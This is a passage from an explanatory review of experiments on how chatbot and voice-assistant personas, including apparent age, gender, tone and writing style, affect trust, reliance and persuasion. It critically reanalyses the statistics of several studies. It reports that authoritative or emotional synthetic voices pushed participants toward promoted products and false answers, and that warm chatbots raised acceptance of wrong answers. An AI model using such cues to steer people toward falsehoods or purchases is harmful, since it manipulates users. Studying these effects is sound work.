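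The two agents, Sylvia and Egbert, both got a median score of 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness. The median likelihood of following the agent's advice was 6 for Sylvia and 5 for Egbert, but the difference was not significant. Of the 16 ratings, only authority differed significantly, and Egbert scored higher. Chance would produce about one significant result in 16 tests, although the earlier survey had also linked age and maleness to authority. Some participants didn't remember that there had been two agents.

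With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on following advice. Egbert also differed from Sylvia in both age and gender, so his higher authority could come from either. Participants' comments suggest that appearance counted for so little because the agents didn't speak, which kept people busy reading the text, and because most people saw the agents as machines or cartoons.

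Clothing may affect perceived competence more than age does. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 47 people filled in a health survey with the help of six avatars. The two avatars who looked like doctors scored about 3.9 out of 5 for competence, while a man in casual clothes scored 3.13. Almost two-thirds of participants picked one of the doctors as their favourite. Like much recent work on avatars, this experiment varied gender and clothing but did not test age.

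### The user's own age

In Goodman's experiment, the user's age made more difference than the age of the voice. Older participants rated their likelihood of following the advice at 6.07 out of 7 and younger ones at 5.40 (d = 0.84), but the two groups trusted the assistants about equally, at 3.25 and 3.16 out of 5. Age may not fully explain the difference in likelihood of following the advice, because the younger group were students earning course credit and the older group were paid volunteers who used voice assistants more often. Older people also have more experience of illness and may be more inclined to take medical advice from anyone.

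Younger people may pay more attention to a persona. *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (2021) found that people under 45 were more likely than older people to consider a chatbot's avatar and friendliness when deciding whether to trust it. Answer quality and grammar mattered most at every age. Goodman's results fit this pattern. Older participants trusted all four voices about equally, but young women trusted the older male voice less than the other three, and young men trusted the older female voice less than the younger male voice.

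In both cases, young people had less trust in the voice that differed from them in both age and gender, as similarity-attraction theory would predict. The rest of the evidence on whether people trust agents of their own age is mixed. In the survey by ter Stal and colleagues, people tended to prefer pictures of coaches close to their own age. David-Ignatieff, Buzeta and colleagues (2023), in *This embodied conversational agent looks very human*, asked 320 Canadians about an agent on a brand's website. The bigger the gap between a person's age and the age they saw in the agent, the less they liked the agent.

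Liking isn't the same as trust, though. David-Ignatieff and colleagues also measured the agent's credibility, which is closer to trust, but the age gap they report is linked to likeability. Ashrafi and colleagues cite ter Stal and colleagues for the claim that people tend to *trust* avatars of their own age range and gender, but in their survey, ter Stal and colleagues found only that people preferred such coaches.

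However, *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022) reports that middle-aged and elderly listeners preferred assistants whose age was far from their own. Goodman also cites a study of recorded human voices in which older listeners found younger speakers more trustworthy.

The conflict may arise partly because older people often don't feel their age. Goodman's older participants were 70 on average but felt about 59, while the young adults felt slightly older than they were. A 70-year-old might therefore feel that an assistant that sounds 70 belongs to a different age group. This also makes it hard for designers to know whether to match users' actual or felt age. David-Ignatieff and colleagues measured how far the agent's age was from participants' actual and felt ages, and participants liked the agent less as either gap grew.

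Goodman tested matching and found that sharing an age group and gender with the voice didn't predict trust. This hardly tested age matching for the older participants, since even the oldest-sounding voice seemed almost thirty years younger than they were. Feeling similar to a voice did predict trust, and each extra point of felt similarity on a seven-point scale went with 0.16 to 0.21 more points of trust. But people may say that a voice is like them because they already like it. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch's result on matching personalities had the same problem.

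The University of Twente's *Look who's talking*, a summary of Silke ter Stal's doctoral thesis, describes the most realistic test of age matching, in which older adults used a health app with several on-screen coaches at home. They were no more satisfied with coaches of their own age and gender, either at first glance or after long-term use, and their favourites changed over time. Ter Stal still recommends adapting an agent's age to the user's preferences, because a good first impression may get people to start using an app. That's plausible, but it concerns engagement rather than trust, and a company could get the same benefit by letting users choose the face themselves.

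## Tone of voice and style of writing

A chatbot's tone is its emotional or social manner of addressing people. Unlike apparent age or gender, tone can change from one sentence to the next, and a company can alter it without giving the chatbot a new name or face.

In speech, tone comes from pitch, speed, loudness and intonation (the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence). "Your parcel will be late" can sound sorry, bored or annoyed depending on how it is spoken. A text chatbot has to convey tone through its wording, by how friendly and formal its sentences are and what personality they express.

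Most experiments vary either the sound of the voice or the wording, but not both. Pias and colleagues, for instance, used voices with a positive, neutral or negative tone, and companies have tried coquettish, gentle and stern voices in sales calls. Experiments with language models usually vary the wording. The effect of sound should be easier to isolate, because several voices can read the same script. Changing the wording tends to change the content too, since a friendlier chatbot often writes more and offers more help.

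### What makes a voice sound authoritative

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a voice's style can steer people towards products and false information. They treat such steering as a possible deceptive design pattern. They used a commercial speech engine to give a female Mandarin voice five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. They made a normal and an exaggerated version of each style, plus a neutral voice modelled on ordinary commercial assistants.

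The researchers based the styles on earlier work. An authoritative voice was supposed to be slow and low, an urgent one fast, loud and slightly high, and a friendly one slightly high and soft. They then measured the recordings. These are the figures for the neutral voice and the normal version of each style:

| Voice | Average pitch (Hz) | Speed (sound onsets per second) | Loudness (dB) | Harmonics-to-noise ratio (dB) |
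|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 | 4.6 | 67.9 | 16.9 |
| Authoritative | 238 | 4.0 | 69.2 | 11.7 |
| Friendly | 225 | 3.9 | 68.3 | 17.2 |
| Emotional | 323 | 4.0 | 69.5 | 12.1 |
| Urgent | 246 | 4.4 | 71.0 | 15.5 |
| Uncertain | 242 | 3.9 | 68.7 | 16.7 |

The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular, musical part of a voice with the noisy part. A lower figure means a rougher or breathier voice.

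The recordings only partly matched the plan. The urgent voice was louder than the neutral one but slightly slower, and the friendly voice was lower in pitch rather than higher. The authoritative voice was less than a semitone below the neutral one, so its authority probably didn't come mainly from low pitch. It stood out more for being slower and rougher. In interviews, participants mentioned intonation most often, then timbre (what makes two voices at the same pitch sound different), and seldom mentioned pitch. Lowering a voice's pitch alone may therefore not make it sound more authoritative.

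Listeners could nevertheless recognise the styles. In a preliminary study, 24 people chose one of six labels for each recording and were right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent by guessing. But they could hardly tell normal from exaggerated versions, and were right 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

### How much an authoritative voice changes choices

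In the main experiment, 36 people used a mock shopping website and a question-answering site. In some tasks they heard several options and picked one, and the researchers counted how often they picked the promoted option. On the question-answering site, that option was false.

The promoted product received 2.9 per cent of choices with the neutral voice, 35.3 per cent with the authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with an exaggerated authoritative voice. The share of choices that went to false answers rose from 22.7 per cent with the neutral voice to 77.3 per cent with the authoritative voice, and exaggerating the voice did not raise it further (76.4 per cent).

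Zhang and colleagues describe the change in shopping, from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent, as an increase of 2,027.6 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but percentage points are the more useful measure here. The relative increase is so large mainly because the starting point is so small. The three shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If the neutral voice had been chosen twice instead of once, the increase would have been 950 per cent, while the gap would only have shrunk from 59 to 56 percentage points. The gap for false answers was almost as large, at 54.6 points, but the relative increase was only 240.5 per cent.

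A sample of 36 is enough to detect an effect this big, especially as every participant heard all the styles and so served as their own comparison, but it is too small to measure the effect precisely. If the shopping figures do come from 34 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 per cent for the neutral voice and from about 45 to 76 per cent for the exaggerated authoritative one, so the gap is large but its exact size is uncertain. With 36 people, an experiment of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

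The sample also can't show whether different kinds of people respond differently. Zhang and colleagues recruited participants by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, and the average age was 22.6 years, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years. They found that age made little difference and took this as a sign that the results apply widely, but their participants were too close in age to test this.

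Factors other than the sound of the voice may also have influenced the results. The researchers adjusted some of the texts to suit the voices, so the wording may have differed slightly. In the question-answering tasks, participants chose the neutral voice 22.7, 27.2 or 34.8 per cent of the time, depending on which style it was compared with. The neutral voice was the same each time, so something else, such as the statements or chance, shifted the results by up to 12 points. Participants also heard many styles in one session, so a recommendation in an unusual voice may have stood out. Bazazi and colleagues' game, in which players saw every gender label in turn, has a similar weakness.

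In shopping, the share choosing the product rose from 35 per cent with the normal authoritative voice to 62 per cent with the exaggerated one. This is also odd, because listeners could barely tell exaggerated versions from normal ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a voice can influence people without their noticing how strong the style is. That's possible, but the same mismatch would appear if part of the rise came from something other than the voice.

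Participants' stated preferences did not always match their behaviour. In the interviews, 20 of the 36 preferred passionate, enthusiastic voices for shopping, and one wanted a warm voice that wasn't too authoritative. Yet the authoritative voice had the most striking effect on which product they picked. Preference and behaviour matched better for factual questions, since 21 of the 36 favoured simpler, more authoritative voices.

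### Friendly writing and satisfaction

Studies of text chatbots most often compare a friendly chatbot with a plain one. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues asked 470 people in the United States to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city within eight minutes. Some got directions from a friendly chatbot called NAVI, some from a direct version of NAVI, and the rest from written step-by-step instructions. Both versions of NAVI ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and described the same route.

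People were more satisfied with the friendly version, rating the conversation 101.9 on average on a scale from 19 to 133, against 95.9 for the direct version (d = 0.36). More of them also found the embassy (76 per cent against 62). The confidence interval for that gap runs from 4 to 24 points, so friendliness seems to have helped, but perhaps only a little.

Friendliness may not be the only reason, however. The researchers told the friendly NAVI to repeat the directions patiently if someone got confused, and told the direct one never to suggest a follow-up or clarification. The two versions therefore differed in helpfulness as well as tone, and a direct chatbot that patiently repeated itself might have done just as well.

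In Derner and colleagues' study, the friendly chatbot made people happier with the conversation but did not clearly make them talk more. People using it sent only about half a message more than those using the direct version, a difference that was not statistically significant, and their messages weren't longer. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that friendliness kept people engaged for longer and so gave them more chances to ask for details, although people who found the embassy did send about 1.8 more messages than those who didn't. Counting messages to measure engagement would have missed the benefit of the friendly style.

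Satisfaction was also a poor guide to success. People who found the embassy were only slightly more satisfied than those who didn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less successful. Derner and colleagues suspect that these users relied on the chatbot too much and checked the map too little.

The written instructions produced the highest success rate. They included details that chatbot users had to ask for, such as that the right church was the tallest one, so the result doesn't mean that conversation is useless. But a company may gain less by improving a chatbot's manner than by putting the necessary information on the page.

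### Do people rely more on a friendly chatbot?

Reliance means acting on what a chatbot says, which can be a mistake when the chatbot is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) separated tone from content better than the map experiment did. The researchers generated neutral answers to six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, then had a warm chatbot rewrite them with emoji, emotional words, a cheerful opening and an offer to keep chatting.

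Each of the 199 participants saw either the six warm answers or the six neutral ones, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot before answering, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. They earned £0.10 for each question they answered correctly, on top of their normal pay.

The participants noticed the difference in tone, rating the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Even the neutral chatbot scored above the midpoint, so people seem to find ordinary chatbots fairly warm.

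When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to pick its answer if it was warm than if it was neutral (p = .030). The odds roughly doubled, so if half of people would pick a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about two-thirds would pick it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues stress the danger in this result, but warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right. The coefficient was 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, although the second narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth probably makes people agree a little more with whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot in this experiment was right exactly half the time, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and people's overall accuracy hardly changed. If a chatbot were nearly always right, extra agreement would do less harm and might help.

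The warm and neutral groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked other sources. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less. If warmth does increase reliance, it seems to affect how people weigh up the answer rather than whether they search elsewhere.

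A smaller experiment hints that a friendly tone could even lead people to check sources more. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (2026), Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem had 57 people read a scripted chat about coffee and heart health. One version was scientific, with statistics and technical terms, and the other was friendly, with emoji, humour and contractions. Each of the chatbot's three replies linked to two sources, and one reply contained an error that the sources would have corrected.

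The researchers had to try twice to make the styles distinct. In a check with 70 people, the first scientific version didn't seem clearly more scientific than the friendly one. The researchers then added more statistics to the scientific version, and took jargon out of the friendly version and added humour. Another 70 people saw a clear difference.

Most participants (38 of 57) never clicked on a source. In the researchers' statistical model, people reloaded source pages more often with the friendly persona but didn't open significantly more different links. The persona's effect seemed to depend on health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. People with high health literacy clicked more with the friendly persona, and those with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy may have found the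 scientific answers hard to follow and looked for help in the sources.

These results are fragile. The model assumes that the variance in page loads is about equal to the average, but it was around 16 times the average, partly because four people loaded source pages more than 20 times. If the model can't account for that extra variation, it will make chance differences look significant. It also estimated many interactions from only 57 people, and some of its coefficients are implausibly large. The 199-person experiment is therefore better evidence on whether tone affects checking.

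Degachi and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people agreed with the chatbot, how accurately they answered, or how much they trusted it and were satisfied with it. But with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. That is about as large as the gap in perceived warmth between Yazan and colleagues' chatbots, and effects on trust and behaviour tend to be smaller than effects on perception.

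### Gloomy chatbots and donations

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot people trust less is not necessarily less persuasive. In the study, 360 people in the EU and UK who had given to charity before chatted for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to give.

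The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers defined these with rules about language. For example, the authoritative version said "we" and avoided questions, while the submissive one said "I" and asked many. The pessimistic version never mentioned hope and dwelt on loss and death.

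People recognised some of these personality traits much more accurately than others. In a separate check with 193 people, 88.6 per cent correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, and 73.6 per cent whether it was emotional or rational, but only 59.1 per cent identified its authority correctly. When the chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. Since many people didn't perceive the chatbot's authority as intended, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of authority.

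Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07). The pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than the optimistic ones (p = .05), but the effect was very small, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.2. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect that small about half the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

Yet people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, by 0.22 points, thought them less competent, by 0.37 points, and felt worse after the chat. Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. Going by those figures, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person. They raised no less, and possibly more, so either something else about pessimism encouraged giving or trust and perceived competence affect donations less than the correlations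 suggest.

Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy language puts people in a bad mood that makes them more compliant. This doesn't fit their data well, because people who felt better after the chat tended to give more. A simpler explanation is that the gloomy messages made the animals' situation sound more serious. People may give to a cause because the need seems urgent, even if they dislike the chatbot that told them about it. This explanation is uncertain, because the study didn't directly test it and participants' empathy for the cause was about the same for all eight personalities.

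Participants were also giving away a virtual €10 rather than their own money, so they had little to lose. A distrusted chatbot might do worse when it asks for a card number.

### Matching the tone to the task

The same tone can help with one task and hurt with another. Zhang and colleagues also asked their participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how willing they were to buy a product and how far they trusted a factual statement about the climate. The first figure in each pair below is for the neutral voice and the second for the styled one:

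| Voice | Willingness to buy | Trust in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 → 3.76 | 4.97 → 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 → 3.23 | 4.91 → 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 → 3.74 | 4.78 → 3.85 |

The friendly and urgent voices seemed to help with selling but made factual claims less believable. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject, and another said it resembled a sales pitch. The claims were false, so the loss of trust protected people. A company giving accurate information would presumably lose trust in the same way.

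The gains in willingness to buy are at most about two-thirds of a point, far smaller than the 59-point jump in choices. These gains are only suggestive, because the overall comparison between neutral, normal and exaggerated voices was not significant for this rating. They do fit the interviews, in which many people associated good sales voices with energy and warmth.

Strong emotion backfired. The normal emotional voice raised willingness to buy by about 20 per cent, but exaggerating it removed nearly all of the gain. An exaggerated urgent voice scored 3.24, lower than the neutral voice's 3.50. One participant said that the urgency was motivating at first but made them resist when it became too intense, and 20 of the 36 participants strongly disliked voices that conveyed false urgency.

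In a task that used medical statements, trust fell from 4.41 with the neutral voice to 3.47 with the emotional one, and one participant said the tone made the information seem less objective. But in the task where people chose between political statements, the emotional voice raised the share who picked the false one from 27.2 to 81.8 per cent. An emotional voice may draw attention to an option without making it more credible, which would matter most when people choose quickly without asking whether they believe it.

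Written styles show a similar split. Participants rated Genç and colleagues' rational chatbots 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones, but the rational chatbots didn't raise significantly more money. Some of Degachi and colleagues' participants thought jokes and informality were out of place in health advice, while others liked them. Some also found the scientific version hard to understand. A calm, plain style is probably safest for factual advice. The evidence for friendliness is stronger when a chatbot guides people through a task, as in the search for the embassy, or tries to sell them something.

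Tone may also matter after the sale. When the assistant in Zhang and colleagues' experiment tried to talk people out of returning a product or leaving a bad review, the friendly voice raised their ratings from 3.29 to 3.85, and the emotional one from 3.06 to 3.67. A hesitant voice lowered them from 3.23 to 2.88. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies usually use one voice for all customer service. On these figures, a warm voice would suit the sale and the complaint, but not a customer who only wants to know whether a product is safe.

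## From a voice to purchase intent: one experiment step by step

Pias and colleagues varied the tone, apparent age and gender of a shopping assistant's voice in one experiment, then asked people how likely they were to buy what it described. They presented the study in July 2024, before voice models that can hold a conversation were in wide use. Their assistant only read a fixed script, using the preset emotional styles of a text-to-speech program.

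### Making the voices

The researchers used Microsoft Speech Studio to generate male and female voices for three age groups: 20 to 30, 40 to 50 and 60 to 70. The positive tones were happy, excited and cheerful, the negative ones were sad and frustrated, and the neutral tone was the program's flat default.

Pilot listeners had trouble judging the age of the oldest voices, so the researchers dropped those voices. "Older" in this experiment therefore means someone in their forties.

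The 78 listeners in the validation study rated each voice's tone from −3 (strongly negative) to 3 (strongly positive) and chose between two age groups, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. A voice counted as middle-aged if most listeners chose the older group. A listener who thought a voice sounded 35 still had to pick one of the two groups, so the gap in perceived age may have been smaller than the labels imply. When Goodman let people choose more freely, they judged even the "older" voices to be about 40 on average.

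These are the average pitches of the finished voices, in hertz:

| Voice | Negative tone | Neutral tone | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger male | 121 | 122 | 205 |
| Middle-aged male | 126 | 129 | 155 |
| Younger female | 203 | 210 | 258 |
| Middle-aged female | 165 | 183 | 248 |

The female voices follow the usual rule that a lower voice sounds older, but the male voices mostly don't. In the neutral and negative tones, the middle-aged man had a slightly higher pitch than the younger one, and probably sounded older because he spoke more slowly (about 17 per cent slower in the neutral tone).

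Tone also changed pitch much more than age did. The cheerful younger male voice, at 205 hertz, was almost as high as the neutral younger female voice. The validation questions covered tone and age group but not gender, so it isn't clear that everyone heard the voice as male.

### The shopping task

Pias and colleagues recruited 335 people through the site Prolific, more than 94 per cent of whom had used a voice assistant before. They asked them to imagine looking for a product and checking its reviews through an assistant. Each person then heard six Amazon reviews of household products such as hand soap, all in one type of voice and either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each review lasted 12 to 17 seconds.

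After each review, participants rated the statement "I am likely to purchase this product". After all six reviews, they rated how compelling and how convincing the voice was, and the average of those two ratings is the study's measure of persuasiveness. Participants spent no money and did not have to identify the tone they had heard.

A persuasive voice should make people more likely to buy after a good review and less likely after a bad one, so the researchers reversed the purchase ratings for bad reviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a rating of 2 would become 6. They call the result the "purchase decision", but it measures how closely people followed the review.

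The sample was small for such a complicated design. The researchers aimed for 320 people based on a calculation for an experiment with four groups, but their experiment had 16 combinations of age, gender, tone and review type, with about 21 people for each.

### How the indirect effect works

Pias and colleagues used mediation analysis, which separates a cue's indirect effect from the rest of its effect. The intermediate step, or mediator, is here the persuasiveness of the voice. In simplified form, the analysis fits two equations:

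persuasiveness = constant + a × voice

purchase decision = constant + b × persuasiveness + c′ × voice

The coefficient a is the voice's effect on persuasiveness. The coefficient b is how much the purchase decision rises with each extra point of persuasiveness among people who heard the same kind of voice. The indirect effect is a × b. The direct effect, c′, is the voice's effect on the purchase decision other than through persuasiveness. The total effect is the sum of the indirect and direct effects.

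For tone, a was 0.56 and b was 0.21. Their product is 0.118, which differs from the published 0.115 because the coefficients are rounded. Moving one step from a more negative to a more positive tone was associated with a gain of about a tenth of a point in the purchase decision, through persuasiveness.

An earlier preprint by Pias and colleagues gives all the coefficients:

| Feature of the voice | Effect on persuasiveness (a) | Indirect effect on purchase decision (a × b) | Direct effect (c′) |
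|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.56 | 0.115 | −0.26 |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Age by gender | −1.3 | −0.27 | 0.007 |

All four indirect effects are statistically significant, but tone has the only significant direct effect. The combination of age and gender has almost no direct effect. The researchers call this "full mediation", meaning that the combination affected purchase decisions only by making the voice more or less persuasive.

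The effects are small. The largest gap in persuasiveness between any two combinations of age and gender was about 0.75 points, which corresponds to about 0.16 points (0.75 × 0.21) in the purchase decision. The type of review made a difference of 1.52 points, almost ten times as much.

The direct effect of tone is also negative and more than twice the size of the indirect effect, and the two add up to −0.145. Although a more positive tone made the voice more persuasive, people who heard it followed the reviews slightly less, if anything. The researchers conclude that positive and neutral tones influence purchase decisions, but they base this on the indirect effect alone.

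They don't report the total effects or their significance. A rough reconstruction from the published standard errors suggests that neither the total effect of tone nor that of age by gender (about −0.26) would be significant.

An indirect effect can be significant when the total effect isn't. The total effect only compares people who heard different voices, while the indirect effect also relies on b, which comes largely from differences *between people who heard the same voice*. If those who found a voice convincing also went along with its reviews, b will be clearly positive even if the voices hardly changed anyone's purchase rating.

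### Which voices were most persuasive?

The study's best-known result is that middle-aged male and younger female voices persuaded people most. The path coefficients show where it comes from. The younger male voice is the baseline, so its score is zero, and these are the others' predicted scores for persuasiveness relative to it:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0 | +0.55 |
| Middle-aged | +0.60 | −0.15 |

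Sounding middle-aged made a male voice 0.60 points more persuasive and a female voice 0.70 points less persuasive. This is a clear interaction effect.

The evidence for the ranking of individual voices is weaker. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Pias and colleagues list only two significant differences among the six possible pairs of the four voices. The middle-aged female voice was less persuasive than both the middle-aged male voice (by 0.67 points, d = 0.40) and the younger female voice (by 0.63 points, d = 0.38). The preprint lists both p-values as 0.05, right at the usual threshold.

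The researchers write that both "winning" voices significantly beat the younger male voice, but neither did after the correction. There may still be a real difference, since the path model estimates the gaps at 0.60 and 0.55 points, nearly as large as the significant ones. Both gaps pass the .05 threshold in that model, which doesn't apply the correction. By a rough calculation, the corrected p-value for the larger gap is about .09. The data are therefore compatible with the headline, but they are stronger evidence that the middle-aged female voice did badly.

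The result also fits poorly with Goodman's experiment on medical advice, in which the younger male voice scored slightly higher on trust. The two studies used different synthetic voices, and a voice can sound odd for reasons unrelated to its age.

The researchers suggest that people found middle-aged men convincing because of their low pitch, but the younger man had the lower pitch in two of the three tones. Slower speech is a more likely explanation, since the authoritative voice in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was also slow and only slightly low. But the middle-aged woman spoke slowly too and it didn't help her, so pace can't be the whole explanation.

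### Tone and review type

Pias and colleagues had favourable reviews read in a positive or neutral tone, and unfavourable ones in a negative or neutral tone. Leaving out mismatches, such as a cheerful voice reading a complaint, makes the recordings more natural, but it means that everyone who heard a positive tone also heard good reviews, and everyone who heard a negative tone also heard bad ones.

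Comparing positive with negative tones therefore also compares the content of the reviews. People might find a frustrated voice unconvincing because of how it sounds, or because they have just listened to six complaints about soap. The path model doesn't separate these explanations, since its diagram has an arrow from review type to the purchase decision but none from review type to persuasiveness. The "large" effect of a positive tone over a negative one could partly come from what the reviews said.

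Two comparisons avoid the problem, because the type of review stays the same:

- Among people who heard good reviews, positive and neutral tones were about equally persuasive.
- Among people who heard bad reviews, a neutral tone was more persuasive than a negative one.

The experiment gives no evidence that a cheerful voice sells better than a flat one. It suggests that a sad or frustrated voice weakens the effect of a bad review, but this matters less to shops, since few want their assistant to discourage purchases. The researchers had expected both positive and negative tones to beat the neutral one, and neither did. Their preprint's summary still credited the positive tone with raising purchase likelihood after good reviews, while the published summary calls the positive and neutral tones similarly persuasive.

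This pairing could also explain the negative direct effect of tone. When a voice sounds fed up while it lists a chair's faults, the chair may seem worse, so people may be less willing to buy it even if they don't find the voice convincing. A flat voice would not have this added effect. Neither the preprint nor the published paper tests this.

Tone might also matter less to real shoppers. The researchers refer to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that superficial cues such as tone persuade people mainly when they aren't motivated to think hard about the message. Participants who imagine buying hand soap have little reason to think hard, compared with someone about to spend their own money on a desk.

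### Persuasiveness was not randomly assigned

The experimenters could choose which voice each person heard, but not how persuasive each person found it. Almost any study that measures its mediator has this problem, which affects b, the link from persuasiveness to the purchase decision.

For b to be the true effect of persuasiveness, nothing else may cause both the persuasiveness rating and the purchase decision, and the purchase decision must not affect the rating. The effect should also be about the same whichever voice people heard, and the questionnaire should measure persuasiveness accurately. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists the first condition among the method's requirements and notes that it usually fails because nobody assigns the mediator, here persuasiveness, at random.

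An obvious common cause here is how trusting a person is, since trusting people may find any voice convincing and also go along with any review. Pias and colleagues asked participants how much they generally trust others, but the path model doesn't include that measure. Cheerfulness is less of a worry, because a person who rates everything highly would seem to follow good reviews but ignore bad ones, whose scores are reversed. The two effects would partly cancel out.

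The order of the questions is also a problem, because people rated persuasiveness only after making all six purchase ratings. Someone who had just said six times that they would probably buy may have called the voice convincing to be consistent. Part of b would then reflect the effect of purchase ratings on persuasiveness ratings. The researchers chose the mediation model that fitted the data best, but good fit can't rule this out, because a model with the arrow reversed may fit just as well.

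*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) shows that a common cause also distorts the direct effect, even when the experimenter assigns the original cue at random. In its example, some students have weekly quizzes, which make them study more. Students who love maths also study more, and they get better grades for other reasons too. If two students studied equally long but only one had quizzes, the one without quizzes studied that long unprompted, so that student probably loves maths more and will get the better grade. Holding study time constant therefore makes quizzes seem to *lower* grades.

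The same thing can happen with voices. Suppose two listeners heard different voices, one frustrated and one neutral, and found them equally convincing. The first listener was convinced despite the unpleasant tone, so they are probably easier to convince in general and more likely to follow the review. Among listeners who find their voices equally convincing, the better tone then seems to reduce the effect of the review. This could produce a negative direct effect like the −0.26 for tone, and it would make the indirect effect look larger than it is, but it wouldn't distort the total effect.

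*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends building the mediator into the design of the experiment instead of only measuring it. For a shopping assistant, researchers could make a dozen voices that a separate group rates as more or less persuasive, assign them to shoppers at random, and see whether purchases rise with persuasiveness. If they did, persuasiveness would be a more plausible cause, though the voices might still differ in other ways.

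### Attractiveness and trust

Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same 335 people again in *Building Trust Through Voice*, replacing persuasiveness with attractiveness and the purchase decision with trust. Participants had rated whether the voice was attractive, caught their attention and gave them a good feeling. For trust, they had rated whether the assistant was dependable, honest, sincere, trustworthy and reliable.

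Positive and neutral tones were both more attractive than negative ones and did not differ significantly from each other. Tone had an effect of 0.54 on attractiveness, and attractiveness had an effect of 0.32 on trust, giving tone an indirect effect on trust of about 0.18. But the direct effect of tone on trust again seems to have been negative, at about −0.20 (not significant), which would cancel out the gain, so tone may have changed average trust very little.

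Pias and colleagues found no significant effect of the voice's age or gender on trust. That doesn't contradict the persuasiveness result, because the published estimates cover age and gender separately, not in combination. If sounding middle-aged raised trust in a male voice and lowered it in a female voice, the average effect of age could be close to zero.

The second analysis uses the same people, voices and pairing of tones with reviews as the first, so it isn't independent support. Someone who liked a voice probably rated it as attractive, convincing and honest all at once. As Simonsohn points out, a mediator can be credited with the effects of other mediators that correlate with it but aren't in the model. Each analysis here leaves out the other's mediator, so neither can show whether attractiveness or persuasiveness produces the effect, or whether both reflect liking.

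### What participants said about the voices

The participants also wrote about what they liked and disliked in the voice they heard, and what voice they would create for themselves. Their comments help explain why a cheerful tone had no clear advantage. Some found it friendly and sincere, and one wanted an assistant with "high energy" that sounded happy to help. Another suspected that the enthusiastic voice was trying to sell something.

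Opinions of the neutral voice were similarly split. One person called it "flat and monotone", while others thought it calm and unbiased. One said it seemed to give "more factual statements, rather than opinions". But it was reading customer reviews, so a flat delivery may make opinions sound like facts. If so, a neutral tone isn't necessarily the safe choice for customers.

Few listeners spoke in favor of the negative voice. One said it "sounded uninterested or almost sad" and made it hard to concentrate on the recommendations. This suggests that its persuasiveness was low because people paid less attention to what it said.

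Comments on age and gender mostly matched common stereotypes. People described middle-aged male voices as confident and experienced, and one wrote, "It sounded like he had been doing this for a while." They described younger female voices as soft, pleasant and soothing. These descriptions roughly correspond to competence for the male voices and warmth for the female voices, so the two may have been persuasive for different reasons. Only an experiment that measured both traits could confirm this.

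The comments are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Each person heard only one type of voice, so nobody compared a younger man's voice with a middle-aged man's. Pias and colleagues also don't count how many people mentioned each theme, using phrases like "some participants" and "a few" instead.

When asked to design a voice, several people wanted one they already knew, such as Morgan Freeman, Ellen DeGeneres or a radio DJ from 1989. Others wanted to switch voices according to their mood, or wanted an assistant that changed its tone to suit the product. The researchers recommend letting users choose, partly to protect them from manipulation. Choice might also raise engagement, but this experiment didn't test that, because no participant got to pick a voice.

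## What a study can show when it does not ask which tone people heard

Pias and colleagues did not ask their 335 shoppers which tone they heard. The labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" come from ratings that 78 other people gave the voices beforehand.

Those listeners each rated 12 of 48 clips, so each clip got about 20 ratings. The researchers sorted the voices by their average rating and don't report how much the listeners agreed. An average of 1 on the scale from −3 to 3 could mean that everyone found a voice slightly positive, or that half gave it a 2 and half a 0. In the second case, many shoppers may have heard nothing cheerful in a "positive" voice.

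### What random assignment still shows

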